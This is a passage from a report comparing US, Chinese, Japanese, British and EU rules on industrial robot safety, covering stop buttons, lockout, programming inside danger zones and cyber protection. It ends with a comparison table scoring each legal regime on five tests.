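To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of the revised ISO 10218, is voluntary, so an employer who ignores it does not automatically break the law. But the employer does take a legal risk, because the standard can serve as evidence that the industry knows about a hazard and how to reduce it.

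Some general OSHA rules are binding and more precise. Employers have to guard dangerous machine parts, and the lockout rule generally requires them to isolate a machine's energy before maintenance if the machine could start unexpectedly. The lockout rule matters more for the maintenance deaths that Layne counted than any requirement for a stop button. Neither rule covers cyberattacks. OSHA might treat a cyberattack as a recognised hazard once a flaw in a particular robot was public, but it would have to prove this case by case.

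### China and Japan

China's Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, also focuses on employers. Safety equipment must meet national or industry standards, and the national robot standard, GB 11291, is based on earlier editions of ISO 10218. Employers may not switch off or damage protective equipment or tamper with its data. Since 2021, doing so has also been a crime if it creates a real danger of a serious accident.

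Workers in China may stop work and leave when an emergency directly threatens their safety, and the employer may not cut their pay or dismiss them for it. On paper, this gives a worker who halts a dangerous robot more protection than a written company policy would. This right doesn't guarantee that a stop button is within reach, and we can't tell from the legal text alone how often workers dare to use it. Cybersecurity rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days of learning of them.

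Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health has included binding rules specifically for industrial robots since 1983. If a moving robot could injure workers, the employer must provide a fence, an enclosure or a similar measure. Guidance from 2013 allows people and robots to share a space if a risk assessment shows that contact would not endanger the people, or if the robot meets the ISO standards.

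The Japanese rules are most precise about programming a robot from inside its danger zone. The employer must set procedures, including the arm's speed and what to do when something goes wrong, and give the workers special training. The person doing the work, or someone watching them, must be able to stop the robot immediately. The robot rules don't cover cyberattacks, and they exclude machines with very small motors.

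### Five tests

The table compares the requirements written into each set of rules. Voluntary standards cover many of the things these rules leave out, and a robot that meets ISO 10218 may be equally safe in all these countries.

| Rules | Involvement tied to risk | Independent stop | Defined safe state | Capable supervisor | Protection from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | No | Implied | Partly: loads must not fall, and power loss must not create a hazard | Partly: information and controls for mobile robots | Yes, in general terms |
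| AI Act duties due to move into it by August 2028 | Partly, for high-risk AI only | A stop, not necessarily independent | Yes, for the AI system | Partly: oversight by design, but no duty to appoint anyone | Yes, for high-risk AI |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mainly from December 2027 | No | No | No | No | Yes, including updates |
| Great Britain | No | Implied | Partly | No | No express duty |
| United States | No | Voluntary standard | Voluntary standard; lockout for maintenance | No specific duty | No specific duty |
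| China | No | Through standards | Through standards | Partly: workers may stop work in an emergency | Partly: suppliers report flaws |
| Japan | No | Immediate stop during programming, not necessarily independent | No general duty | Yes, during programming | Not in the robot rules |
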